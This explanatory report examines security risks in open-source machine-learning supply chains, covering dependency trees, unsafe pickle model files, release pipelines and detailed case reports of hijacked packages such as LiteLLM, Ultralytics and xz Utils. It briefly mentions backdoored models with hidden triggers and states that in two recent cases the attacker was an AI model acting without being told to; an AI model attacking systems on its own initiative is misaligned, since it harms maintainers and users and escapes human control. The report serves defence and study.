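# Security risks from community-maintained open-source machine-learning software

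## How machine-learning software and models reach their users

Machine-learning software is code that people use to train, run and query statistical models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Much of it is open source, meaning its authors publish the code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, usually for free and with no promise that it works. A developer who builds an application on it often writes a small amount of original code and installs the rest from public websites, along with a model that someone else trained. The path from all these authors to the user is called a software supply chain. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a model they already trust, so they install the harmful part themselves.

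### From an install command to a running model

A small firm that wants to summarise customer emails with a language model on its own machines can set one up with two commands. The first, `pip install vllm`, installs vLLM, a program that loads a model and answers requests to it. The second, `vllm serve meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct`, downloads one of Meta's models and starts it. The software company Red Hat (2026) has used the same two commands to explain how much they depend on.

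The installer, pip, looks up the name on the Python Package Index (PyPI). PyPI is a package registry, a public service from which people install software packages. pip downloads vLLM and reads its list of dependencies, the packages it needs to run. PyPI Stats' *vllm* page lists more than 40 of them for version 0.12.0, including the numerical library NumPy, client software for OpenAI and Anthropic, and a parser for half-finished JSON text. Many of these have their own dependencies, which are called transitive dependencies of vLLM. pip installs every direct and transitive dependency that is missing, though the developer typed only vLLM's name.

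The size of dependency trees varies widely. *PyPitfall* (2025), a study of 378,573 packages on PyPI, found an average of 2.6 direct and 129.6 transitive dependencies per package, though the transitive figure counts a package again each time it appears on another branch. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code behind 52 language models. The 30 with a dependency file listed an average of 11.9 packages each.

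*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) assembles a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, covering every job from collecting data to monitoring a live system. The projects declare 4,664 packages between them and pull in 11,508 once transitive dependencies are included. They contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the transitive packages add about 309 million more, or nearly four lines for every line in the projects themselves. Few applications would use all 48 projects, but the count is incomplete because it omits the transitive dependencies of C and C++ components.

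By default, pip installs the newest version of a package that meets the stated requirements. A developer can prevent this by pinning the dependency, which means specifying its exact version, ideally with a checksum (a short fingerprint of the file) so that a substituted file fails to install. Machine-learning teams often pin for compatibility rather than security. Red Hat, for example, keeps a file of versions that work together, because on AMD hardware a mismatch between the PyTorch library and the Triton compiler it relies on can cause failures that are hard to trace.

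A looser measure is a dependency cooldown, which delays installing any release until it has been public for a set time. Version 26.1 of pip has an option for this. When Willison (2026), a software developer, set a four-day wait and installed a command-line tool whose version 0.31 was three days old, pip installed version 0.30. To see what it has installed, a firm can generate a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Red Hat, which rebuilds the whole dependency tree from source, produces an SBOM for every package.

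The `vllm serve` command fetches its model from Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a public service for sharing trained models). *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, which means people can download its trained parameters, or weights, but, as with many such models, not its training data. A programmer can work out what software does by reading its source code, but can't work out how a model will behave by reading its weights, which are billions of numbers. Nor can an outsider rebuild the model and compare, because two runs of the same training procedure give different weights, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain. A checksum can confirm that the file arrived intact, but it can't show how the model was made.

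A model's file format also affects how safe it is to load. For years people mostly shared models as pickle files. Pickle is Python's own format for saving objects, and a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object. One of those instructions can be to call a function, so whoever writes the file can make it run a command on the computer that loads it. Python's *pickle* documentation warns that the module "is not secure" and that people should load only data they trust. Hugging Face designed safetensors as the replacement. A safetensors file contains a header describing arrays of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, so there is no code to run. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reports that safetensors is now the default format on the hub.

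### Who maintains each layer

Every project in this stack has maintainers, the people with the right to accept changes to it or publish its releases. Who they are and who pays them varies by layer.

NumPy, the numerical layer, does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. Its governance document describes it as "a community-owned and community-run project". A steering council looks after it, and NumFOCUS, a US charity, handles its money and legal affairs. Not all contributors are volunteers, since NumPy's *About Us* page mentions institutional partners that employ people to contribute as part of their jobs. Newcomers become maintainers by doing visible work. When NumPy added one in June 2026, *Welcome Kumar Aditya as a new maintainer* (Nathan, 2026) cited six months of contributions and the newcomer's standing as a core developer of Python.

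Researchers define and train models in PyTorch, the training framework, and vLLM is the serving software built on top of it. Both belong to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. They change too fast for almost any user to read all the new code before upgrading. The PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*, an update from mid-2026, reports 4,415 code changes to PyTorch in one quarter and a vLLM release every two weeks.

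If the firm wants to send its harder emails to a commercial model, it can add a gateway, which passes requests to any of several model providers through one interface. A popular gateway is LiteLLM, made by a start-up called BerriAI. It supports more than 100 providers, according to Real Python's *LiteLLM* entry. The investor Y Combinator says BerriAI has a team of ten and names Adobe and Siemens among LiteLLM's users. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (Mozilla.ai, 2026) reports that the package has over 95 million downloads a month.

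The people whom public debate tends to call "the community" work under different arrangements, and the differences matter for security. NumPy is a volunteer project in the loose sense above. PyTorch and vLLM are foundation-hosted, which means that a non-profit holds the name and the governance, and companies lend staff to do much of the work. Both kinds of project are community-maintained, in that their maintainers owe users no contractual service. LiteLLM is company-run. One firm decides what goes into the software and may have salaried engineers on call, but users who have bought nothing from the firm have no contract with it, just as NumPy users have none with its maintainers.

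The distinction between company and foundation projects is not always clear. Safetensors moved from Hugging Face to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, so the Linux Foundation now holds its trademark and repository, but the same two Hugging Face maintainers still lead it day to day. The risk of a bad release depends more on who can publish than on who holds the trademark, and the move seems to have changed little about who can publish so far. Governments define their own categories of project for legal purposes.

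### How a release gets out

Maintainers of larger projects rarely build releases by hand. They set up a release pipeline, the automated steps that test, build and publish a new version of a package. Pipelines have traditionally authenticated with a publishing token, a secret that lets its holder upload releases to a registry. These tokens are long-lived. According to PyPI's publishing guide, a thief can keep using a stolen token until the owner notices and revokes it.

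Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored secret. The service that runs the pipeline, such as GitHub Actions, issues a short-lived proof of which pipeline is running. PyPI compares that proof with the pipeline the project has registered and, if they match, returns a token that works for 15 minutes. Attackers have much less to steal, but they can still get in through a carelessly configured pipeline. PyPI warns in its notes on the security model that weaknesses there "can be equivalent to credential compromise".

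A pipeline can also attach a provenance attestation, a signed record of which pipeline built a file and from what source. Users can check this record to detect a file that somebody built on a laptop and uploaded with a stolen token. The attestation doesn't help if the attacker is inside the pipeline, because the harmful file then has a valid signature, as Cesarano and Monperrus note.

When a package on the registry has no attestation, users tend to assume that it matches the public source code, but nothing ensures that it does. Red Hat once accidentally shipped a build of xFormers, a library that vLLM uses for part of its calculations, without the code for AMD processors. The build succeeded and the package installed normally, and the mismatch went unnoticed until vLLM crashed on one type of AMD hardware weeks later. Engineers then traced the problem to a missing setting in the build environment.

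### Four routes to harm

An attacker who steals a project's publishing token or breaks into its pipeline can publish a harmful version under the project's real name, known as a hijacked release. This happened to LiteLLM in March 2026. The project's maintainers are also victims of the attack. Users who have pinned an earlier version, or who wait some days before upgrading, have a good chance of avoiding the harmful version.

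A malicious or deceived maintainer is harder to guard against, because the harmful change comes through the normal channel with valid signatures. The best-known example is the 2024 backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool. The person who added it had first won the existing maintainer's trust. Projects grant maintainer rights to people who contribute useful work, so a patient impostor can earn them.

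Some security flaws start as a programmer's mistake that somebody later finds a way to exploit. The damage depends a good deal on how many other packages rely on the flawed one. In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) mapped 13,486 packages for language-model work and found that the five best-connected had an average of 1,207 dependents each. A flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, can affect more than 1,300 packages directly or indirectly. Pinning and cooldowns, which help keep out hijacked releases, also keep out repairs for accidental flaws.

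A harmful model file can cause damage in two ways. It may contain code that runs when the file is loaded, as pickle allows, or the model itself may have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The safetensors format prevents code from running on loading but does not protect against backdoors. Models also spread much as packages do, because people adapt one model into another. Nguyen and colleagues traced a single sentiment classifier, which a scanner had flagged as able to run code through pickle, to 449 public code repositories and 24 further models that developers had trained from it. Such a flag does not establish that anyone meant harm.

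Whichever route an attacker takes, the machine they reach tends to be a valuable target. Gateways hold keys for all the model providers a firm uses, and a thief with those keys can run queries at the firm's expense. (Mozilla.ai, which stresses this danger, offers a rival gateway, but the danger follows from the purpose of any gateway.) Training and serving jobs often carry credentials for the cloud accounts where the data and models are stored. Cesarano and Monperrus add that one pipeline may build packages, export models and deploy them to production, with credentials for each step. The processors are also costly to rent, so an intruder can profit by using them to mine cryptocurrency or run models for somebody else.

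### How small chances add up

Even if any one dependency is very unlikely to go bad, a long list of them may not be. Let p be the chance that an attacker compromises a given dependency within a year. The chance that it stays clean is 1 − p. If the dependencies are independent of each other, the chance that all n stay clean is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one compromise is

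1 − (1 − p)^n

The values of p below are illustrative, not measured. The values of n are 9, the number of required dependencies on PyPI Stats' *transformers* page; 40, roughly the number of vLLM's direct dependencies; 200, a guess for a mid-sized application; and 11,508, the size of Cesarano and Monperrus's full reference stack.

| Dependencies (n) | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
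| 9 | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 11,508 | 68.4% | over 99.9% |

While the result is small it is close to n times p, so doubling the dependencies roughly doubles the risk.

The formula wrongly assumes that packages are compromised independently. Packages share maintainers, pipelines and credentials, so one theft can open several at once. For a given p, this clustering makes the chance of at least one compromise lower than the formula gives, but it means more packages are compromised in bad years. If all n packages were always compromised together, the chance of at least one compromise would be just p. The value of p also differs between packages, because a gateway that holds many keys is a better target than a progress-bar library.

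The table also gives the chance of a compromise somewhere in the tree, not the chance that it reaches the user. A hijacked release reaches the user only if they install it before somebody takes it down. If the chance of that is 1 in 20 each time, the table's 18.1% chance of a compromise becomes about a 1% chance that one reaches the user. Pinning and cooldowns reduce the chance of installing a hijacked release, which a firm can control far more than it can control p.

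Each kind of evidence about the size of these risks has limits. A case report can show that an attack route works, but not how often attackers use it. Counts of unsafe files on a hub measure exposure, but many exposed users may never be harmed. Experiments test a scanner or file format only against the attacks the researchers thought of. Vulnerability records contain only the flaws that somebody looked for, so a well-studied project can look worse than a neglected one. Survey results depend on which maintainers respond. Laws and company policies specify what people should check, which often differs from what they actually check.

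## Case reports: hijacked releases of machine-learning packages

Since 2022 attackers have hijacked several packages that machine-learning developers install. They hijacked LiteLLM, the gateway made by the start-up BerriAI, twice in seven months. The LiteLLM cases are the best documented, because the company, the PyPI registry and many security firms published accounts of them. BerriAI rebuilt its release pipeline after the first attack, in March, and the rebuilt pipeline published the malware in the second attack, in October.

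### Two earlier cases

PyTorch offers nightly builds, which are daily test versions made from the newest code. In December 2022 these builds required a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's maintainers hosted on their own download server. They had not registered the name on PyPI, so an attacker registered it there. The usual install command made pip check both places, and pip installed the attacker's copy. From 25 to 30 December, people who installed the Linux nightly build with pip also received a program that collected SSH keys (which log a user in to other computers), other files from the home directory, and environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords. After learning of the attack, the maintainers removed the dependency, renamed their own package and registered a placeholder on PyPI. The attacker had not broken into PyTorch, and its stable releases were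 unaffected.

In December 2024, an attacker compromised the release pipeline of Ultralytics, a company that publishes the YOLO image-recognition models. The attacker proposed a change to the project on GitHub from a branch whose name contained commands, and one of the project's automated workflows ran the name as code. This let the attacker plant code in files that the pipeline reused between builds. The pipeline then published two versions, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. Version 8.3.41 was available for about 12 hours. A user noticed and reported that the package on PyPI did not match the source code on GitHub.

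Ultralytics already used trusted publishing, but it had kept an old publishing token, which the attacker used two days later to upload two more harmful versions. Both LiteLLM cases also depended on a credential that should have been revoked.

### LiteLLM, March 2026: a security scanner exposes the publishing token

The March attack began in Trivy, a separate open-source project from the firm Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy automatically before each release. According to Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM*, the group TeamPCP exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's release automation in late February 2026 and stole a privileged access token. Trivy's team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but the replacement was incomplete and the group kept some access.

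On 19 March, TeamPCP used that access to publish a harmful Trivy release, version 0.69.4, and to move Trivy's version tags. A tag is a readable label that points to a particular state of the code, and anyone with enough rights over a repository can point it somewhere else. Pluto Security counted 76 of 77 tags moved on the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub's pipelines, while BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* gives the count as 75 of 76. Projects that had used a tag to stay on a particular version of Trivy therefore received the harmful code. The code searched each pipeline it ran in for passwords, keys and tokens.

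One of those pipelines was LiteLLM's. The company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, named three weaknesses that together let the scanner reach the publishing token:

- LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy, so the pipeline picked up the compromised version.
- All the pipeline's steps ran in one shared environment, so the scanning step could see what the publishing step needed.
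- The credentials for PyPI and for the container registries (which distribute ready-to-run images of the software) sat in that environment as long-lived secrets.

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They used the stolen credentials to upload both versions directly, bypassing LiteLLM's normal build and release process. The company found no malicious code in the main branch of its public source, so a user who read the source before upgrading would have seen nothing wrong.

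Versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 differed in when the malware ran. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the attackers put it in LiteLLM's gateway server in both versions, and it ran when a program loaded the gateway. Version 1.82.8 also added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python processes .pth files whenever it starts, so the malware ran every time any Python program started on the machine, whether or not the program used LiteLLM. In PyPI's slightly different account, the malware ran on installation. The difference hardly matters for 1.82.8, because pip is a Python program and the next pip command would have run the malware. It matters more for 1.82.7, since a machine that installed the package but never loaded the gateway may not have run it.

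The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, and credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services and for Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of servers. It encrypted the data and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that looks official but does not belong to BerriAI.

The attackers had also made a mistake. The .pth file launched a new Python process, which triggered the file again, so the processes kept multiplying. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* credits the discovery to a developer named McMahon, whose machine ran out of memory shortly after Python started. FutureSearch, the company that hosted McMahon's findings, later published a timeline that lists a forced reboot at 11:09, with about 11,000 processes running. McMahon then investigated with the coding assistant Claude Code, and at first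 suspected that Claude Code itself had got stuck in a loop. The harmful file was found at 11:40. At 11:58 McMahon downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI, confirmed that it still contained the malware, and emailed PyPI's security team. At 12:02 McMahon published a warning that Claude Code had written.

Security researcher Rami McCarthy connected LiteLLM's pipeline to the Trivy attack within hours, according to BoostSecurity. By the next morning, Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026) had relayed the official advisory to a public security mailing list, with Trivy as the apparent source. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), which the company revised as it learned more, also pointed to Trivy and raised the possibility that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account.

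### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* puts it at 2 hours 32 minutes, from upload to quarantine, which stops people installing a package. PyPI's figure is much more likely to be right, because the registry carried out the quarantine and has the records, and its breakdown fits the discoverer's account. PyPI received the first report of malware 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload at 10:39. That was 11:58, the minute McMahon emailed PyPI according to FutureSearch's timeline. (The timeline gives no time zone, but the match suggests UTC.) If the packages had been up for only 40 minutes, they would have been gone by 11:19, and McMahon could not have downloaded one at 11:58.

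The shorter figure still spread widely, and a firm that relied on it could have cleared exposed machines. LiteLLM gave safer advice than its headline figure implied, warning anyone who had installed or upgraded the package with pip between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that they might be affected.

PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two harmful versions, and from these it estimated how many users install LiteLLM without pinning it. The exposure lasted 152 minutes, so the harmful versions went out at a rate of

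119,000 ÷ 152 ≈ 783 downloads a minute.

In an ordinary week people install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times. A week has 10,080 minutes, so the middle of that range gives

17,500,000 ÷ 10,080 ≈ 1,736 installs a minute,

which PyPI rounds to about 1,700. Somebody who had pinned an older version would have gone on receiving the older version during the attack. Only those who accepted the newest release would have received the malware, so their share of all installs is roughly

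783 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 46%.

With 20 million installs a week the share falls to 39%, and with 15 million it rises to 53%. PyPI gives it as 40–50%.

That range reflects only the uncertainty in the weekly total. The calculation also assumes a constant install rate, but the rate varies. The attack fell on a Tuesday, during working hours in Europe and early in the morning on the US east coast. The true unpinned share is lower if LiteLLM's usual install rate at that time is above its weekly average, and higher if it is below. Mozilla.ai's higher baseline of 95 million downloads a month would give about 36%. A share between a third and a half seems reasonable.

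The figure also measures installs rather than people or firms, so it does not mean that nearly half of LiteLLM's users fail to pin it. Most installs of a popular package come from automated systems that set up a clean machine, run some tests and discard the machine. A company whose pipeline does this a thousand times a day without pinning adds far more installs to the count than a company that pins the package and builds once a week.

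### Why downloads are not victims

The 119,000 downloads are not a count of victims. Some would have been repeated runs of the same pipeline, and others would have been copies fetched by security firms for study or by mirrors, which are servers that keep copies of whole registries. A throwaway test machine may have held no credentials worth stealing, and some machines with 1.82.7 never loaded the gateway.

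Download counts can also understate how many machines were exposed. A developer who built a container image during the attack downloaded LiteLLM once, but may have run the image on hundreds of servers. Many people also received LiteLLM as a transitive dependency of another tool, such as a framework for building AI agents, and might not have known they had it. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because its build file pinned its dependencies.

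The best attempt at a count of victims came almost five months later, on 11 August, when the security firm CloudSEK published a list of more than 2,500 organisations and around 434,000 build pipelines. The blogger paddo (2026) explains in *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* that CloudSEK reconstructed the list from stolen data the attackers had left in public. The companies named in press coverage included Nvidia, Samsung, Siemens and the London Stock Exchange Group.

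The count of organisations is plausible, but the count of pipelines is harder to interpret. It is more than three and a half times the number of downloads from PyPI, so it can't be a count of pipelines that each fetched LiteLLM from the registry. Company mirrors could account for some of the gap, since one download can serve many internal builds. CloudSEK's data may also include pipelines that TeamPCP compromised through Trivy, or count each run of a pipeline separately. An organisation's appearance in the data does not show that anyone used its credentials. Despite the headline of *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, Ofonagoro (2026) writes only that the releases "may have exposed" them.

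Firms had trouble telling whether they were affected because they had to search the logs of every automated build that ran that day for two version numbers. LiteLLM published scripts contributed by users to help with the search.

### The attacks spread to other packages

PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use stolen credentials to hijack more packages. Malware on a developer's machine finds a publishing token, the attackers use it to put malware in that developer's package, and the new malware finds more tokens.

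The Trivy compromise also led to harmful releases of telnyx, a package for using the services of a telecoms company of the same name. Telnyx has little to do with machine learning, but it is a useful comparison for response times. PyPI received its first report 1 hour 45 minutes after the upload. The package was quarantined 1 hour 57 minutes later, or 3 hours 42 minutes after the upload, automatically because enough of PyPI's trusted reporters had flagged it. This still took longer than the quarantine of LiteLLM, which 13 separate users had reported. A harmful release of a popular package infects more people per minute, but more people are also able to notice and report it.

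In April 2026 attackers hijacked PyTorch Lightning, a library that handles the routine parts of training a model. In May attackers hijacked mistralai, the French company Mistral AI's official package for calling its models, an attack that LiteLLM described in a notice to its users. On 11 May the security firm Aikido Security discovered a coordinated campaign, nicknamed "Mini Shai-Hulud", that had published harmful versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and two on PyPI. One of the two was mistralai 2.4.6, whose malware ran when a program imported the package. LiteLLM sends requests directly to Mistral's service instead of using the mistralai package, which gives it a smaller n in the formula given earlier. Its users were therefore safe unless they had installed mistralai separately.

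### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM stopped publishing releases after the attack and brought in Google's incident-response firm Mandiant and the security-testing group Veria Labs. It replaced its credentials and deleted roughly 6,000 old branches from its code repository. It resumed releases on 30 March with a new pipeline it called "CI/CD v2".

LiteLLM's new design addressed the three weaknesses behind the March attack. The project ran security scans in an isolated environment with no access to secrets, moved the code that published releases to a separate repository from the code that tested them, and replaced the stored PyPI token with trusted publishing. It also began signing its container images so that users could check where they came from, and pinned the third-party components in its GitHub workflows.

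The company kept spending on security through the summer. In *August Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaffer reported 79 security fixes in a month and a new Director of Security. By October, LiteLLM was probably better defended than most open-source projects of its size.

### LiteLLM, October 2026: the project's own pipeline publishes malware

LiteLLM posted several updates while investigating the October attack, and later warned that some of their claims were wrong or incomplete. This account follows the final version, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), by LiteLLM's Director of Security, Oliver Jensen, and a colleague. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026) supplies some of the exact times.

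On 27 May someone at the company added a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental system for running AI agents that write code and propose changes on GitHub. Staff quickly spotted the error, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys to be revoked. But nobody revoked the master key, so it still worked.

The platform needed a GitHub token so that the agents could propose changes. LiteLLM had given it a token from the account of the owner of its GitHub organisation, with all of the owner's rights. A cautious set-up would have used a token from a dedicated account with rights to do little else. GitHub had issued the token after the owner logged in with two-factor authentication, so GitHub did not require a second factor again, even for sensitive actions.

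On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the owner's token, which gave them control over all the company's repositories. Shortly after 22:10 UTC, the attacker created throwaway branches in internal repositories, with workflows that sent out any secrets available to the company's automated systems. The attacker obtained the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights and deleted the record of the workflow runs minutes later. They also entered several other internal systems, mainly looking for keys to commercial AI models.

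The attacker waited until 21 October to publish anything. LiteLLM's release repository fetched the source code from a GitHub account called BerriAI, and the attacker wanted it to fetch from a lookalike account, Berri-AI. They first proposed this as an ordinary change, but the repository had strict rules about who could approve changes, and the proposal failed. They then used the owner's token to switch the rules off and made the change directly.

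The attacker should have faced one more obstacle, because publishing a release normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule so that it could release more often, allowing any engineer to approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release with one engineer's stolen token and approved it with another's.

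The pipeline then built LiteLLM 1.107.0 from the lookalike repository, signed it and published it to PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. The container images followed at 11:46. Minutes later the attacker deleted the records of the run.

Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security firm Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06, less than half an hour after the upload. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, just before 6 a.m. in California. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23, about 1 hour 44 minutes after the upload. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to the container registry.

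This time, using the official container image did not protect anyone who upgraded. The attacker's image took over the labels `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` (Cornelißen 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*), so a server set to fetch the current stable version received the malware. A firm that reasonably switched from pip to the container image after March, because the image had been safe then, could have been infected in October.

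In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) found a credential stealer and a separate backdoor that could let the attacker return. Both ran every time Python started. According to Cornelißen, the malware stole the kinds of credential that the March malware took, as well as passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools, and the keys for model providers that LiteLLM stores in its database. The stolen data went to www.litellm.dev, another official-looking address.

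The attacker quickly used the stolen credentials. According to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, the security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Wiz also found that within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models each account could use. That was early evening the same day in Europe, so a firm there that waited until the next morning to change its keys would have been too late.

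The download rate was about 470 a minute, compared with 783 in March. If LiteLLM's normal traffic had stayed at 1,700 installs a minute, the unpinned share would have fallen to about 28%. This is weak evidence that users learned from March, because Wiz and PyPI may count differently and LiteLLM's normal traffic could have changed considerably in seven months.

### Why the March repairs did not stop the October attack

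LiteLLM has acknowledged that the hardening it did after March did not prevent the October attack. The reason is fairly clear from comparing the safeguards it had then with Wang's account of the attack.

| Safeguard | What happened in October |
| --- | --- |
| Trusted publishing, with no stored PyPI token to steal | The release came from the real pipeline, so PyPI accepted it |
| Separate repositories for testing and publishing | The owner's token gave control of both |
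| Signed releases | The pipeline signed the harmful version like any other |
| Container labels for past releases that nobody can alter | The attacker published a new release and left the old ones alone |
| Strict approval rules on the release repository | These stopped the attacker's first attempt, until the owner's token switched them off |
| Approval from a device in the office | LiteLLM had relaxed this rule a few days earlier |

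Most of these safeguards protect against a thief who is outside the pipeline or stuck in one part of it, as the March attackers were, but they do much less against someone who can control what the pipeline builds. In its first post on the October attack, LiteLLM stressed that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The controls look much less independent in the final account, because one token could override nearly all of them. Wang concedes that the owner's token would also have let the attacker relax the office-device rule if the company had not already done so. Wang thinks the attacker used the engineers' tokens mostly to keep the logs looking normal.

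The repairs were still worth making because they forced the attacker to take steps that were easier to detect, such as switching off the protection on a repository. The attacker took those steps between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, at least half an hour before the release went out. An alarm on such changes might have given LiteLLM time to stop the release, although it was around three or four in the morning in California.

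LiteLLM also only partly fixed its handling of credentials after March, when its pipeline had exposed long-lived credentials to a step that didn't need them. The new design removed the PyPI token, but in October the attacker was still able to collect two engineers' tokens from the company's automated systems. The Agent Platform, which was not part of the release process, held the most powerful credential.

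In each of these cases, the attacker got in through a credential that the team had not revoked. Ultralytics' team kept an old publishing token after it no longer needed one. Trivy's team replaced most of its credentials on 1 March, but not all. LiteLLM's team put its master key on a list to revoke but never revoked it. Each team knew about the problem or had already adopted a better arrangement. Teams may leave the job unfinished because revoking a key can break whatever still depends on it, and often nobody is sure what that is.

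### Who ran the projects

Companies run all but one of the packages in these cases, and none fits the description often central to public debate about open-source security, of an overworked volunteer with no time to secure widely used software. BerriAI runs LiteLLM, Ultralytics runs the package of the same name, and Lightning AI runs PyTorch Lightning. Mistral AI and Telnyx publish mistralai and telnyx for their own customers. Trivy belongs to Aqua Security, which sells security products. Only torchtriton came from a community-maintained project, PyTorch, which had moved to the Linux Foundation a few months before the attack and relied heavily on engineers from large companies.

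These cases don't support the claim that hijacks happen because maintainers are unpaid. LiteLLM had paying customers, a Director of Security and outside auditors when its own pipeline published malware. It also had paid staff, but none of them were awake when the attack began. Some of its problems are more likely at a company than in a volunteer project. It relaxed its approval rule to get releases out faster, and it had connected an experimental product to the owner's account.

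Money did help with the aftermath. Few volunteer projects could hire Mandiant within days, or publish a detailed account of an attack two days after it happened. LiteLLM's paying customers also fared better in both attacks, since the March attack didn't affect its hosted service and the October attack didn't affect its private enterprise release.

It would be just as wrong to conclude that company-run projects are more dangerous. Six of the seven hijacked projects named here are company-run, counting Trivy, but that figure means little without knowing how many of the packages worth attacking are company-run. If companies run six out of every seven popular tools that handle valuable credentials, then six in seven is what chance alone would produce. Attackers choose targets for what they can steal. Gateways, client packages for paid services and security scanners all sit close to valuable keys,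 and companies make most of them. A numerical library like NumPy has as many users or more, but it handles no keys of its own. (That would not protect its users, since malware in any package can read whatever is on the machine.)

These reports cover only projects that attackers succeeded in hijacking, so they can't show whether volunteer projects are hijacked more often than company-run projects with similar numbers of users and similar access to credentials. They also can't show how much a particular practice, such as leaving a scanner unpinned, raises the risk. An unpinned Trivy was one cause of the March attack, but many other projects must have run the poisoned scanner that week without losing control of their releases, and nobody has published a count of them.

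### The attacks nobody noticed

Case reports cover only the hijacks that somebody detects, and the March hijack was detected partly through luck. The packages had been up for well over an hour before PyPI received any report, which came from someone whose computer had crashed. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that if the attackers had written better code, nobody would have noticed and they would still be stealing secrets. "Still" is probably too strong, because security firms routinely scan new PyPI releases, and in October one of their researchers caught malware that had no such bug within half an hour.

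The October attacker controlled LiteLLM's repositories for 11 days and copied credentials from several internal systems, but the company did not notice until the harmful release came out. An attacker who only read private code and used stolen keys sparingly might never have been found. Reported cases therefore lean towards attacks that are conspicuous or widespread, and towards popular packages that many people watch. The exposure times of two to four hours in the 2026 cases are probably typical only of attacks on well-known packages. Inconspicuous malware in a package with a few hundred users could go unnoticed for much longer.

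## Case reports: attackers who win a maintainer's trust or break into a hub

LiteLLM's attackers stole the credentials they used. An attacker can also earn access by doing useful work for a project until the maintainer shares the right to publish, or can attack the hub that users download from instead of an individual project. Attackers have tried both since 2021, and in two of the most recent cases the attacker was an AI model that nobody had told to attack those targets.

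### xz Utils: two years of useful work, then a backdoor

xz Utils is a set of tools for compressing files. It includes a library, liblzma, that other programs use for the same job, and nearly every Linux system has a copy. Lasse Collin had maintained it for more than a decade, mostly alone and without pay. In late 2021 an account named Jia Tan began sending the project small, useful patches.

In the spring of 2022, other accounts began complaining on the project's mailing list. One, named Jigar Kumar, objected to how long patches waited and said nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that health problems had limited the time available, that xz was an unpaid hobby project, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. None of the complaining accounts has any visible history in software development outside the years of the campaign. Investigators suspect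 that whoever ran the Jia Tan account also ran them.

The complaints were effective partly because patches were in fact waiting and a competent helper was available. By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly and was publishing releases. Most of the several hundred changes made under that name seem to have been ordinary maintenance.

Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained the backdoor, as did version 5.6.1 two weeks later. Jia Tan had hidden the harmful code inside compressed files that the public repository stored as test data. The files did nothing until a build script unpacked them, and that script was only in the release archives, which Jia Tan prepared and uploaded separately. Someone who read the whole repository would have found unreadable test files, which are expected in a compression project, but no code that used them maliciously.

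The attacker's target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use xz itself, but several Linux distributions (organisations, such as Debian, that assemble complete Linux systems) had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, which starts and supervises other programs. Systemd's library loaded liblzma, which is part of xz. This made xz a transitive dependency of OpenSSH, though neither project's developers had asked for it. On an affected machine, anyone with the attacker's private key could run commands through OpenSSH.

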